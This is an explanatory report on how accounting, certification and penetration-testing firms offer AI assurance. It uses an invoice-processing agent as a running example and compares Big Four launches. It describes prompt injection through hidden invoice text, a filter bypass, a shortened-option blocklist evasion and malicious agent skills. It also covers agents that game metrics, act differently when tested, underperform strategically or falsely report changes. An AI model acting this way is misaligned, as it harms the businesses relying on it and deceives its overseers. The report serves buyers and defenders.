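# AI assurance by external auditors: testing, red teaming and security frameworks

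## What AI assurance is and who provides it

AI assurance is independent work that gives third parties grounds to trust claims about an AI system or the organisation that runs it. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term comes from accountancy and is also used in cyber security and quality management. The guide divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against agreed benchmarks, and communicating them. British officials also count a developer's checks on its own product as assurance. External assurance is more useful to a buyer, because the developer has an interest in a favourable result.

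For example, a company wants to buy an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools) to process its supplier invoices. The agent opens incoming emails, reads the attached invoices, matches them to purchase orders and prepares payments for a clerk to approve. The vendor claims that the agent reads amounts correctly, keeps bank details confidential and never releases money by itself. The buyer cannot inspect the vendor's code or interview its engineers, so it asks for a report from an outside auditor.

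The buyer learns only about what the auditor examined. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells such assessments, writes that executives choosing AI vendors need to know who did the work, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they excluded. Exclusions are easy to miss. If the auditor examined how the vendor stores bank details but never sent the agent a forged invoice, a clean report gives the buyer no evidence about forged invoices.

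Similar checks already exist. The accounting firm Kaufman Rossin validated AI agents that Bretton AI sells to financial institutions for customer identity checks, money-laundering investigations and sanctions screening. According to The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents*, the firm reviewed the agents' accuracy and stability, whether a person can trace how they reach a decision, and how Bretton manages changes to them. A principal at the firm also pointed to the agents' design, which combines a language model with fixed rules and has a human review each case before the final decision.

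### The vendor, the auditor and the reader of the report

Accountants do this kind of work under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts. The standard requires a relationship between three parties, which *Three-party relationship*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes. The responsible party is accountable for what is being examined, and in the invoice case this is the vendor. The users are the people the report is for, in this case the buyer and perhaps its bank or insurer. The practitioner, or auditor, gathers the evidence and writes the conclusion.

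Either the vendor or the buyer may hire the auditor, and the choice affects what the report is useful for. A buyer who hires the auditor can have it examine the buyer's own concerns. ICAEW treats this as the normal arrangement when the report concerns an outsourced service provider. If the vendor pays, one report can serve many customers, including prospective ones. The auditor should then accept the job only if it can identify a typical reader. Otherwise, it may be unable to judge whether the criteria (the written requirements against which it judges the subject) are suitable. If the vendor posts the report on its website, there is also a risk that people will read it without understanding its purpose. AI vendors commission such work. For example, Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, carried out its first certification assessment of an AI agent for Cresta, which sells a customer-service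 AI platform.

The invoice agent's vendor may well rent the underlying language model from a fourth organisation, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of such a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Auditing only the invoice vendor therefore leaves a gap, and the buyer should at least ask which model the agent uses and who tested it.

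### Management, controls and behaviour

An outside check can examine a vendor's management, its controls or the behaviour of its AI agent. A management check covers whether the vendor has made someone responsible for AI risks, assesses those risks before a release and acts on complaints. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers these practices. Controls are specific measures against a failure, such as a rule in the payment software that blocks any transfer without a clerk's approval. American accountants already report on a service provider's controls over security and related matters in SOC 2 reports. Behaviour is what the agent does when, for example, an invoice arrives, and auditors can assess it only through tests or records of real use.

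A good result at one level is weak evidence about another. A vendor can hold regular risk meetings and keep perfect access logs while its agent misreads €1.250 on a German invoice, which means 1,250 euros, as 1.25 euros. Or the agent may do well in every test while the vendor has no procedure for repeating the tests when it changes the software.

Accounting firms have moved sooner towards assuring the controls around AI systems than the systems' behaviour. In *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025), EY's UK technology risk leader, Pragasen Morgan, said that none of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, because models will not always react the same way in a given scenario. A month later PwC UK (2025) launched formal independent assurance for AI. This is consistent with Morgan's statement, because PwC's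 formal assurance covers a client's controls around its AI systems. The firm kept its testing of AI tools for accuracy and fairness as a separate advisory service.

The kind of check a company receives may depend on where it sits in the supply chain. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, says she expects examinations of functionality mostly at developers and examinations of governance at the companies that deploy AI. The buyer of the invoice agent would then have its own governance checked and would depend on the vendor for evidence about the agent. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, tries to cover more than one level at once. According to Sensiba, which sells assessments against it, an outside auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, while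 the company that publishes the standard runs thousands of adversarial prompts.

### What goes in and what comes out

Sellers use the words "audit" and "assurance" for very different services. A buyer can tell them apart by asking what the provider receives at the start and what document it produces at the end.

| Service | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation engagement | A subject, or a written claim about it; stated criteria; evidence from records, staff and systems | An accountant's report with a written conclusion for outside users |
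| Certification | A published standard, and evidence that an organisation or product meets it | A certificate with a stated scope |
| Penetration test | Written permission, a list of systems in scope, sometimes test accounts or source code | A list of weaknesses, with the steps to reproduce them and proposed repairs |
| AI red teaming | The same permissions, plus model and prompt versions, the agent's tools, and a definition of unacceptable outcomes | Records of attacks, their success rates over repeated runs, and proposed repairs |
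| Consulting advice | The client's question and circumstances | Recommendations to the client |

The American definition of attestation, which the accountants' insurer CAMICO reproduces, covers examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures. An examination aims for reasonable assurance, the higher level, and ends with a positive statement that the subject meets the criteria. A review gives only limited assurance, in which the accountant gathers less evidence and states that nothing came to light to suggest the subject fails the criteria. Under agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out specified steps and reports the findings without giving an opinion. "An accountant attested to it" could describe any of the three, so it helps a buyer to ask which one the vendor bought.

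In certification, a body independent of the seller confirms that a product or service meets a set standard of quality or performance, according to *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*, a summary of government guidance by the law firm Burges Salmon. In accreditation, another body assesses whether a certifier, laboratory or inspector is competent and impartial. Britain's accreditation body is UKAS, which has been developing accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* uses the term "conformity assessment" for testing, inspection and certification before a product enters the market.

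AI red teaming resembles penetration testing but has a different goal. A penetration tester tries, with permission, to break into a system, for instance by finding an unprotected server behind the invoice agent. A red teamer tries to make the agent violate its security, safety or reliability requirements, and may be able to do so without breaking in, for example through a PDF that any supplier could email to the agent. Ajayi's *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, a manual from the security firm Hacken, treats conventional security testing as still necessary and adds tests of retrieved content, memory, tool use and human oversight. The client supplies architecture diagrams, an inventory of prompts, the agent's tool permissions and a list of actions that always need human approval. Ajayi states that a red-team assessment is not a legal opinion, conformity assessment or certification.

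The boundary between assurance and consulting causes the most trouble. "Without standards we have advice, not assurance," as the UK government puts it, and Kissin found that some products sold as "assurance" amounted to light-touch advice. The same firm may offer both. An auditor can begin with a readiness review, doing some testing and recommending improvements before the formal engagement. ICAEW warns that the auditor must limit how much it helps design and implement controls at this stage, or it will later judge its own work, which accountants call a self-review threat. Some sellers avoid the word "assurance" because regulators restrict its use in some places. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that her company calls its product an "evaluation report" for that reason.

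### Who does the work

Accounting firms bring licensing and long-standing attestation rules, though many were still exploring AI assurance in mid-2025, according to CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025). Certification bodies audit organisations against a published standard. One of them, Schellman, sought accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 so that it could guide clients through AI risks, its staff explained in Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. Penetration-testing firms extend their authorised attacks from networks and web applications to models and agents. Smart-contract auditors, who examine programs that hold and move assets on a blockchain, have also expanded into AI. Hacken began as a smart-contract auditor, and Halborn sells *AI Red Teaming* alongside its smart-contract assessments. Specialist evaluators such as METR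 and Apollo Research study the capabilities and behaviour of AI models.

These categories overlap. Sensiba is an accounting firm that also sells ISO certification work and penetration tests, so a buyer learns more from the service named in the contract than from the type of firm. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know governance, controls and evidence, and that neither training qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system.

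The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British AI assurance market at more than 524 companies, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024, but described third-party firms as a relatively small portion of it. AI developers supply most of the rest, according to Kissin. Demand is growing from investors, who now ask for assurance evidence in due diligence, and from insurers, who weigh it in coverage decisions, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, an article by the British technology trade body techUK.

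Accounting firms' use of AI to audit company accounts is separate from AI assurance, in which someone checks the AI itself. In a KPMG pilot, more than 100 AI agents reviewed the financial statements of a company in the FTSE 250 share index alongside a conventional audit, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). AI used in audits can also undergo assurance. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, announced that Schellman had assessed its agents for AIUC-1 certification.

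### Failures peculiar to AI

An AI agent's output can vary for the same input. The invoice agent may flag a suspicious bill on Monday and approve an identical copy on Tuesday. Auditors therefore can't rely on a single test, as they often can with an automated rule in conventional software, which they assume will work the same way until somebody changes the code. Ajayi has testers repeat relevant cases, record the number of runs and the share that succeed, and compare attacks with harmless inputs, rather than automatically treating one surprising answer as a finding.

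Language models also hallucinate, which means they state fabricated claims fluently. The agent might justify a payment by citing a purchase order that does not exist, and the clerk reviewing it would catch this only by looking up the order. Professional firms have the same problem in their own work. Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, cites recent failures to control hallucinations at large firms as a reason for caution about AI in auditing.

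Prompt injection is an attack in which text makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content that the model reads while working. For example, a fraudster could use hidden white text on a white invoice to instruct the agent to treat a new bank account as verified. The attack is possible because the model receives both the vendor's instructions and the supplier's document as text and may fail to distinguish between them.

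The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's tools. Tool misuse means the agent takes an action it should not, with or without an attacker. For example, it might overwrite a supplier's bank details while trying to clear a mismatch. A transcript is poor evidence of what the agent did, since an agent can write that it has changed a record when it has not. Ajayi tells testers to verify the actual change or authorisation decision, and warns clients against treating written instructions to the model as a substitute for access control.

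An agent's behaviour can also change when the frontier developer updates the underlying model. An agent that used to reject duplicate invoices may start letting some through, even though the invoice vendor has not changed its own code. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

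Two other failures make the evidence itself unreliable. A system games its measured goal when it raises its score without doing the job the score is meant to measure. If the vendor trains the agent to maximise the share of invoices it clears without human help, the agent may learn to mark doubtful ones as matched, and its published success rate will rise. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If every invoice in a batch comes from "Sample Supplier Ltd", it might follow the approval rule, then skip it in live use. Brundage and colleagues expect strategic underperformance by AI systems to become more likely as their capabilities grow. An auditor who runs more tests of the same recognisable kind will not find the problem, because the agent will pass those too.

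## How accounting firms entered AI assurance

In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC told the Financial Times that they were preparing to sell assurance over AI systems, such as those that drive cars or detect cancer. Kissin reported the plans and did not list KPMG among the firms. All four firms now advertise AI assurance. Most of it covers the controls around an AI system. Some includes tests of the system itself, but the firms rarely state publicly what result would count as a failure.

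Seven weeks after the FT report, Aitchison (2025), writing for the research company TechMarketView, listed Deloitte's Algorithm Assurance Practice, EY's AI Assurance Framework and KPMG's Trusted AI framework as existing offers. A buyer can learn little from these names, because a framework may be a set of principles that guides a firm's advice or a set of criteria behind a formal opinion. PwC UK had just begun to offer formal independent assurance. Aitchison thought this put pressure on its competitors and expected them to follow soon.

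### Why the firms want the work

The firms expect companies to pay for proof that their AI works. Richard Tedder, an audit partner at Deloitte, told Kissin that companies will want assurance over AI that manages critical functions, and so will individuals who rely on AI for their health or finances. Marc Bena, PwC UK's chief technology officer for audit, gave a more immediate reason, saying that clients were developing trial versions of AI products and then hesitating to deploy them.

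Vendors also seek assurance to help them sell their products. If the maker of the invoice agent can show prospective buyers an accountant's report, it may spend less time answering their questions about risk. PwC's product page, *Building trust in your AI systems*, lists companies preparing to sell AI products to large organisations among the firm's likely customers. It also mentions boards and regulators, which have begun to ask how companies govern and test their AI.

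These descriptions come from sellers of AI assurance, and demand may be weaker than they suggest. British officials concluded in 2024 that both demand and supply were below their potential, according to Burges Salmon. Government research cited by Kissin found higher demand in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. The International Accounting Bulletin reported that KPMG has aimed its services at some of the same industries, along with retailers and AI start-ups.

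Regulation gives companies another reason to buy assurance. A company subject to a new AI law may want an outsider to confirm that it complies, although Kissin warns that some products sold as assurance check compliance with only one piece of legislation. Insurance may also increase demand. Some insurers now cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools such as customer-service chatbots. These insurers have to estimate how often a chatbot will fail and how much each failure will cost, and an outside report could help with both.

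The firms also have a precedent in environmental, social and governance (ESG) assurance. Companies pay auditors to check figures such as carbon emissions, and the accounting firms hope AI will bring them similar profits. Other providers also did ESG work, and the UK's audit regulator, the FRC (2025), took evidence from both groups when it studied sustainability assurance and proposed remedies to help the market function. AI also poses a different technical problem, because the invoice agent may behave differently after its next update, while a company's carbon emissions for 2025 are a fact about the past.

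Accountants face competition in AI as well. ICAEW held its first conference on AI assurance in May 2025. Kissin describes the large firms as trying to shape the field before nimbler start-ups take the work. Aitchison points to two groups of rivals. The large IT services companies Infosys, Wipro and TCS have extended their software-testing businesses to AI, and Credo AI and Fiddler AI sell software for governing and continuously monitoring AI systems.

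### What each firm launched

In May 2025, before the FT report appeared, KPMG launched AI Trust, a set of services it was building with the workflow-software company ServiceNow, according to Inside Public Accounting's *KPMG Launches AI Trust Services* (2025). Kalkine Media's *KPMG Launches AI Trust Services to Transform AI Governance, Enabled by ServiceNow* describes how the services help a company keep an inventory of its AI tools, sort proposed tools by risk and validate them before launch. AI Trust is mainly software and procedures for companies that want to govern their own AI, and it doesn't give outside buyers an accountant's conclusion about that AI.

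On 3 June 2025, the day after the FT report, PwC (2025) announced "Assurance for AI" in the United States and called it "first-to-market". Hundreds of British firms were already supplying some form of AI assurance, according to the government research that Kissin cites, so the claim is true only if the market is defined narrowly. PwC Canada (2025) launched the service also in June, PwC UK followed in July, and PwC Australia has launched it too. PwC CEE (2025), the firm's Central and Eastern European arm, was still using the phrase "first-to-market" in November.

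The American launch covered several kinds of work under one name. PwC offered an independent view of an AI system's robustness and fairness, but it also offered to assess the client's own testing and monitoring. For example, if the invoice vendor's engineers test their agent on 1,000 invoices before every release, PwC might check that they ran the test each time, recorded the failures and fixed them. If all 1,000 invoices are in English, these checks won't show how the agent handles German ones, so the auditor also has to judge whether the test set is adequate.

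PwC UK separated the two kinds of work more clearly. Its formal assurance service covers controls and follows professional standards from bodies such as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes ISAE 3000. A separate advisory service tests AI tools for accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness. A buyer who sees PwC's name on a document therefore needs to know which service produced it.

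PwC has since added two products that are easier to identify. Its AI Risk Report is an assurance report under AICPA standards, the rules that American accountants follow in attestation engagements. In Canada, the firm began certifying organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2026 and said it was the first of the Big Four to do so, according to Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026). This certification covers how an organisation manages AI but does not test how its agents behave.

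KPMG followed PwC into formal assurance in September 2025, two months after Aitchison's prediction. Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, lists four new services. In the first, KPMG assesses the risks of a client's AI model, tests the controls around it and measures the system's performance statistically. For the invoice agent, KPMG might check that the payment software blocks unapproved transfers and measure the agent's error rate on a sample of invoices. In the second, model validation, KPMG tests a model's accuracy, assumptions and compliance with regulation.

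KPMG's third service, "real-time systems assessments", checks whether AI-related updates and new systems affect a company's controls over financial reporting. It is not live monitoring of an AI agent, as the name might suggest. The service could matter to the buyer of the invoice agent, since a faulty update might put wrong amounts into the buyer's accounts. It would not necessarily reveal that the agent had disclosed a supplier's bank details.

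The fourth service is attestation against a defined standard. KPMG's examples include SOC reports, the US government's FedRAMP programme for cloud services, the security requirements of the SWIFT payments network, and HITRUST, a security framework that originated in health care. All began as ways to check security or service providers' controls. An attestation against one of them may not cover whether the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a PDF.

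EY announced its AI assurance services on 7 April 2026, in a press release mostly about its use of AI in financial audits. A short passage describes assurance for clients covering "AI diagnostics, governance, risk management, and controls", which EY says helps organisations assess their readiness and manage AI risks (EY, 2026). Both could be advice, and EY does not specify whether clients receive a formal conclusion. EY also reports that AI tools support 160,000 audit engagements, but this figure describes its own audit work and does not measure how much AI assurance it sells.

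Deloitte expanded its AI Controls and Assurance services on 12 August 2026. The services combine advice and assurance (Deloitte, 2026). Deloitte helps clients set up AI governance, redesigns their controls, validates models and assesses their readiness against standards. It also works with technology companies to build controls into AI products from the start, and cites its experience with SOC reports and certifications. To support its case for the services, Deloitte cites its own survey, in which 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years and 21% reported mature governance for them. The gap indicates a market for advice on governance, but the survey does not show how many of these companies would pay for an independent opinion.

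Smaller accounting firms have sometimes been more specific about individual jobs. Kaufman Rossin named the agents it validated for Bretton AI and described what it reviewed, and Sensiba named Cresta as the client for its first assessment of an AI agent. Grant Thornton launched an "enterprise assurance practice" in October 2026, according to Gaetano (2026) in *Tech news*, but that label could cover many subjects besides AI systems, so it is weak evidence of an AI assurance service.

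### Requirements before release and in operation

Among the firms behind these launches, KPMG has published the most detailed account of its approach. *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2026), a guide from KPMG's UK firm, groups AI risks under ten pillars: accountability, data integrity, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, safety, security, sustainability and transparency. KPMG drew on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It describes the guide as illustrative and incomplete, and tells companies to combine it with their existing IT and data controls.

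Under KPMG's guide, developers should build security into a model's design before release and consider explainability from the start of a project. KPMG warns that leaving explainability out early on can affect the system's performance and how people use and trust it. Organisations should also check that their data are accurate and complete. During operation, they should watch for declining performance, maintain the system and respond quickly to safety threats. People should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to override its decisions. For the invoice agent, this means someone checks the error rate after launch and the clerk can reject a payment the agent has prepared.

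An auditor can test some of these statements almost as written. To check the override requirement, the auditor can ask the clerk to reject a payment and then look in the payment system to see whether the money stayed in the account. Other statements have to be made more specific first. KPMG says an AI system should operate "at the desired level of precision", but someone has to choose that level before an auditor can say whether the system passed. The invoice vendor might decide that the agent may misread no more than two amounts in 1,000 on a fixed set of invoices that includes foreign currencies and poor scans.

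The UK guide lists categories of risk but gives no test procedures or thresholds like these. It defines safety and security with the same sentence, which doesn't help an auditor decide how the tests for each should differ. KPMG offers to tailor the guide to a client for a fee. It may be reasonable to set thresholds separately for each engagement, since an error rate that is tolerable in a tool that summarises meetings could be disastrous in one that pays suppliers. But if every client gets its own thresholds, two favourable reports may mean different things, and a buyer comparing vendors has to read both sets of criteria.

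KPMG applies a similar approach to AI agents in its brochure *AI Trust* (2025). The firm divides an AI system's life into strategy and development, data preparation, modelling, evaluation, and deployment and monitoring. Its security service develops controls over what agents do on their own, and its system cards document the agents' actions and decisions. The assurance service then evaluates whether an agent stays within "acceptable risk boundaries", which the brochure does not define. A usable boundary for the invoice agent would be that it may prepare a payment but may never release one or change a supplier's bank details.

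PwC's product page is organised around questions for management, one of which is whether the client has designed and implemented its AI controls properly and whether they operate as intended. Accountants treat design, implementation and operation as separate matters. In the invoice case, the approval control is adequately designed if no payment can go out without a clerk's approval. The vendor has implemented it if the rule is switched on in the live software. An auditor can examine the design before release, but needs records from a period of use, such as six months of payments matched to approvals, to find out whether the control operated as intended.

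On the same page, PwC also asks whether the client has dealt with bias, security, supplier risks and model drift, which is a change in a model's performance over time. PwC says its assurance covers how AI systems perform against "recognized criteria" for governance, security, privacy and model development, but it doesn't list the detailed criteria there. AICPA standards cover how the accountant carries out the engagement but don't set an acceptable error rate for an invoice agent, so a buyer should ask PwC's client for the criteria along with the report.

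EY and Deloitte gave less detail in their launch announcements. EY says it developed new audit tools in line with its nine principles of responsible AI, but it does not present those principles as criteria for judging a client's system. Deloitte says its services follow its Trustworthy AI framework, but the announcement does not set out the framework's requirements. The invoice vendor could not tell from either announcement which tests its agent would have to pass before release or how often those tests would be repeated afterwards.

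The firms also differ in how clearly they say who tests the technology. KPMG offers to do hands-on testing itself, and Deloitte offers model validation. PwC uses teams of AI specialists and people who know audit and attestation. EY does not explain in its announcement what work its "AI diagnostics" involve.

| Firm | Main launches | Who tests the AI system | What the client receives | Public detail on requirements |
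|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Assurance for AI from June 2025; ISO/IEC 42001 certification in Canada from February 2026; AI Risk Report | In the UK, a PwC advisory service; formal assurance covers the controls | An assurance report, a certificate or advice, depending on the service | Professional standards and broad subjects; no detailed criteria on the product page |
| KPMG | AI Trust in May 2025; four AI assurance services in September 2025 | KPMG, in its quantitative assessments and model validation | Governance software, advice, test results or an attestation report | Ten pillars with risk categories in the UK guide; named outside standards for attestation |
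| EY | AI assurance services in April 2026 | Unspecified in the announcement | Diagnostics and work on governance, risk and controls | No client criteria in the announcement |
| Deloitte | Expanded AI Controls and Assurance in August 2026 | Deloitte offers model validation | Advice and assurance, including experience with SOC reports | The announcement names a framework but omits its requirements |

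KPMG also warns that it may be unable to sell some of these services to companies whose accounts it audits, a restriction that matters for its independence. KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, an AI agent platform it built, had passed an outside check and received AIUC-1 certification. The certification gives buyers some information about the platform but very little about the quality of the assurance work KPMG does for others.

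### Whether the firms will vouch for a model

EY's Pragasen Morgan expressed the most direct public reservation in June 2025, before most of these services existed, when he told Kissin that the firms were "still quite a way away" from giving unequivocal assurance over an AI model. City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools* presented his remark as being about how soon EY would launch a product, but in the original interview he was talking about how much certainty an accounting firm could offer.

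Part of his concern was that a firm could face large liability claims if an AI product it had assured later failed. Suppose 300 companies buy the invoice agent after reading the same clean report, and a flaw in the agent sends payments from all of them to a fraudster. One mistaken conclusion could lead to 300 claims. The harm might also be many times the audit fee, which gives the auditor a reason to limit what it promises.

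Morgan's other reason, that models change as they take in data, applies to some AI systems more than others. The language model inside an invoice agent usually does not retrain itself after every email, and a vendor can often keep using the same version for a time. This would make an auditor's job easier, but the agent would still not be fully predictable, because its answers may vary from run to run and a new document or software update can change them further.

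"Unequivocal" is also a stricter standard than accountants apply to company accounts, where even reasonable assurance leaves some risk that the auditor has missed an error. An accounting firm could therefore accept Morgan's view and still give an opinion on a narrower claim. For instance, the invoice vendor might claim that between March and August its agent never released a payment without a clerk's approval. An auditor can check this by comparing payment records with approvals. The auditor would have far less evidence for judging a claim that the agent is safe for any customer, with any invoice.

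Since Morgan spoke, all four firms have launched or expanded services, and KPMG and PwC now sell formal assurance under established standards. PwC makes the strongest claim, saying its AI Risk Reports give evidence that clients design, deploy and manage AI systems to produce consistent, reliable outcomes. This claim concerns how clients build and run their systems with the aim of reliable results, and does not guarantee that a model's next answer will be correct.

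EY has remained cautious. In April 2026 it described the complexities of providing assurance on AI as "dynamic and still emerging". A Deloitte executive said in August that the firm assesses what a client's AI "actually does", and KPMG offers statistical tests of AI systems. Both go beyond checking policies and access logs. But none of the four firms promises unequivocal assurance over a model in these announcements, so Morgan's reservation still appears to describe their position.

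### How many suppliers there are

The most widely used official count of AI assurance suppliers comes from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in November 2024. DSIT had commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the market's size and growth and to examine barriers to growth and possible policies, according to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*. The previous section's figures of 524 companies and £1.01 billion come from the DSIT report. The companies employed an estimated 12,572 people, according to Burges Salmon.

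The 524 companies include suppliers of consulting, training and advice, so the total greatly overstates how many firms could give the invoice buyer an independent opinion. Only 84 specialised in AI assurance, up from 17 in a government study the year before. The UK government's September 2025 roadmap gives the figure of 524 in its foreword and an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms in its introduction, without reconciling the two.

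Official forecasts also differ. In 2024 officials thought the British market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035, and the 2025 roadmap raised that potential to more than £18.8 billion. Both figures depend on removing obstacles to growth, so they are better read as scenarios than as predictions. They help explain why large accounting firms would enter a market that is still modest.

A newer count covers AI security, which overlaps with AI assurance. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), published in July, reports 111 AI security providers, up from 66 in a 2025 study. Researchers found the 66 through desk research, while the 111 comes from the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). DSIT treats the increase as market growth, but some of it could reflect differences between the two searches, especially because companies in this field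 often rename what they sell.

For the mapping, the research company Pye Tait contacted 127 possible AI security providers and surveyed 50 between November 2025 and January 2026. It checked their answers against company registers and websites. The sample was small and not statistically representative. Seven respondents had their headquarters abroad, and 15 (30%) had at least 250 employees, compared with 5% of the software-security sample.

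The survey gives some independent support to the motives accounting firms describe. A large majority of providers said clients wanted protection from breaches and disruption, more than half cited regulation, and just under half cited contracts. But 70% of the AI security providers said more client demand would help them expand, which suggests that many could take on more work. Half already referred to the government's AI security code or the related global standard when creating or selling services.

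The count of 111 would include a firm that attacks the invoice agent to see whether it leaks bank details, but not one that only checks whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly, which is also AI assurance. Penetration testing remains the dominant service among the providers counted.

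## How penetration-testing firms entered AI assurance

Penetration-testing firms came to AI from their work on web applications and cloud systems. When clients added chatbots to their websites, testers had another part of the application to attack. In *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), the risk consultancy Kroll calls its move into AI testing a "natural evolution" of its web and cloud assessments. Kroll completed more than 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025. In these assessments, testers attack the AI system itself, whereas accounting firms mostly examine the controls around it.

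### What testers already knew and what they had to add

A penetration test usually begins with scoping, in which the client and the testers agree on which systems the testers may attack and record this in the rules of engagement. For the invoice agent, the scope might cover the agent, its mailbox and a copy of the payment software. Then, in threat modelling, the testers work out who might attack the system and what they would want. A likely attacker here is a fraudster posing as a supplier. During exploitation, the testers email forged invoices and check whether a payment to the fraudster's account reaches the clerk. Finally, they report how the attack worked and how the vendor can stop it. Bishop Fox's *Security Testing for AI* describes much the same phases for AI systems.

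Testers with ordinary security skills can still find serious flaws in the software around a model, sometimes without knowing anything about language models. CertiK, a smart-contract auditor, describes one such flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents. The platform blocked a dangerous command option, "--compress-program", by looking for that exact text. The underlying tools also accept shortened options, so attackers got past the block by typing "--compress-prog".

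Penetration testers had to start counting attempts when they tested AI agents, because an agent's output can vary between runs. If an attack works 2% of the time and each run is independent, a tester who tries it 50 times still has about a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed. Ajayi cautions that even a report based on many repetitions cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

Testers also had to attack models through the documents they read. One of Kroll's clients, a retailer, used an AI agent to process refunds. Customers uploaded a picture of a receipt or invoice, and the agent either approved the refund or sent the case to a person for review. When Kroll's testers placed specific text over the invoice image, the agent approved the refund immediately.

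Conventional testers already look for unsafe software libraries, but an AI vendor may also use someone else's model, training data or "skills", which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. In late January 2026, CertiK found that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw, were malicious. A company that installs one of them may give an attacker access to everything its agent can reach. CertiK has since built a Skill Scanner to check third-party skills.

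An agent's permissions also need their own tests. The security firm SRLabs checks authorisation on every action an agent can call and pursues prompt injections until they reach "a real action or a real disclosure". For the invoice agent, a tester would log in with the agent's account and try to release a payment. If the payment software allows it, the only safeguard against paying a forged invoice is that the model follows its instructions.

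### What the firms test and what clients receive

In Kroll's *AI Security Testing Services*, consultants send the model adversarial prompts, review the client's cloud settings and test the surrounding application. They also ask the developers to complete a survey about the model, its training data and the components that testers cannot reach. The survey gives the testers useful background, but its answers about training data are the developers' own account.

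Kroll's published cases give some idea of how deep its tests go. An online pharmacy had a chatbot that looked up drug information sheets before answering and used a content filter to block attacks. Kroll's team got past the filter and made the chatbot give inaccurate drug information. In a health insurance app, the testers found that they could generate a guidance document containing malicious code, which an attacker might use to steal health data. Kroll also works with clients before launch, for example by testing the guardrails of a retailer's chatbot that a third party is building.

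Some results depend on how much risk the client accepts. Another company used an AI agent to verify callers by asking about their past transactions before they could reset their passwords. Kroll warned that a successful prompt injection could disclose those transactions. It still considered the design consistent with the client's risk tolerance, because human call-centre staff had long followed the same process. This comparison may understate the risk, because a fraudster can try hundreds of wordings on an AI agent with little effort, and one that works may also work on other customers' accounts.

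Bishop Fox's consultants test language models and the web applications around them. They can also imitate a longer campaign, such as phishing a company's engineers to reach its model files or slipping poisoned data into training. They use automated tools to run known attacks and to hold long conversations that would be impractical to conduct by hand. The consultants then look for ways to combine weaknesses. For instance, if an agent can run code, an attacker might manipulate it into revealing its cloud credentials. The client receives a report describing the path of each attack, its effect on the business and a proposed fix, usually along with a walkthrough and a retest.

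Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security and Safety* goes further into how a model is built. The firm examines training data, the software pipelines that produce and deploy models, and the hardware they run on. It also compares models' ability to attack or defend computer systems with that of human experts and of novices who use AI. Clients receive a working demonstration of each exploit, along with code-checking rules and test programs that their engineers can keep using.

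Trail of Bits says it publishes everything, but it lists only two public AI assessments, both from 2023. It spent two weeks on SafeTensors, a file format for storing models, and four weeks on YOLOv7, a model that recognises objects in images. Neither is an agent, so the invoice vendor would learn little from these reviews about how the firm would test its product.

NCC Group's *Securing AI* is much less specific. The firm offers to identify security risks in AI systems and models by assessing them against unnamed "industry standards". It has built dedicated infrastructure for testing AI, and a life sciences client praises its comprehensive reports and readouts. NCC Group may well do detailed work, but a buyer would have to ask how many times it repeats an attack and whether it tests an agent's tools.

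HackerOne instead uses a pool of outside security researchers. Synack, which has a similar model, described its pool as more than 1,500 vetted researchers around the world who send findings to the client in real time through an online platform. A pool can bring more varied ideas to a test than a small team. For example, a researcher who reads German may be the only one to try an invoice for €1.250, which means 1,250 euros in German notation. If nobody reports a problem, the client needs to know how many researchers took part and what they tried, since the lack of reports could also mean that few people tested the system.

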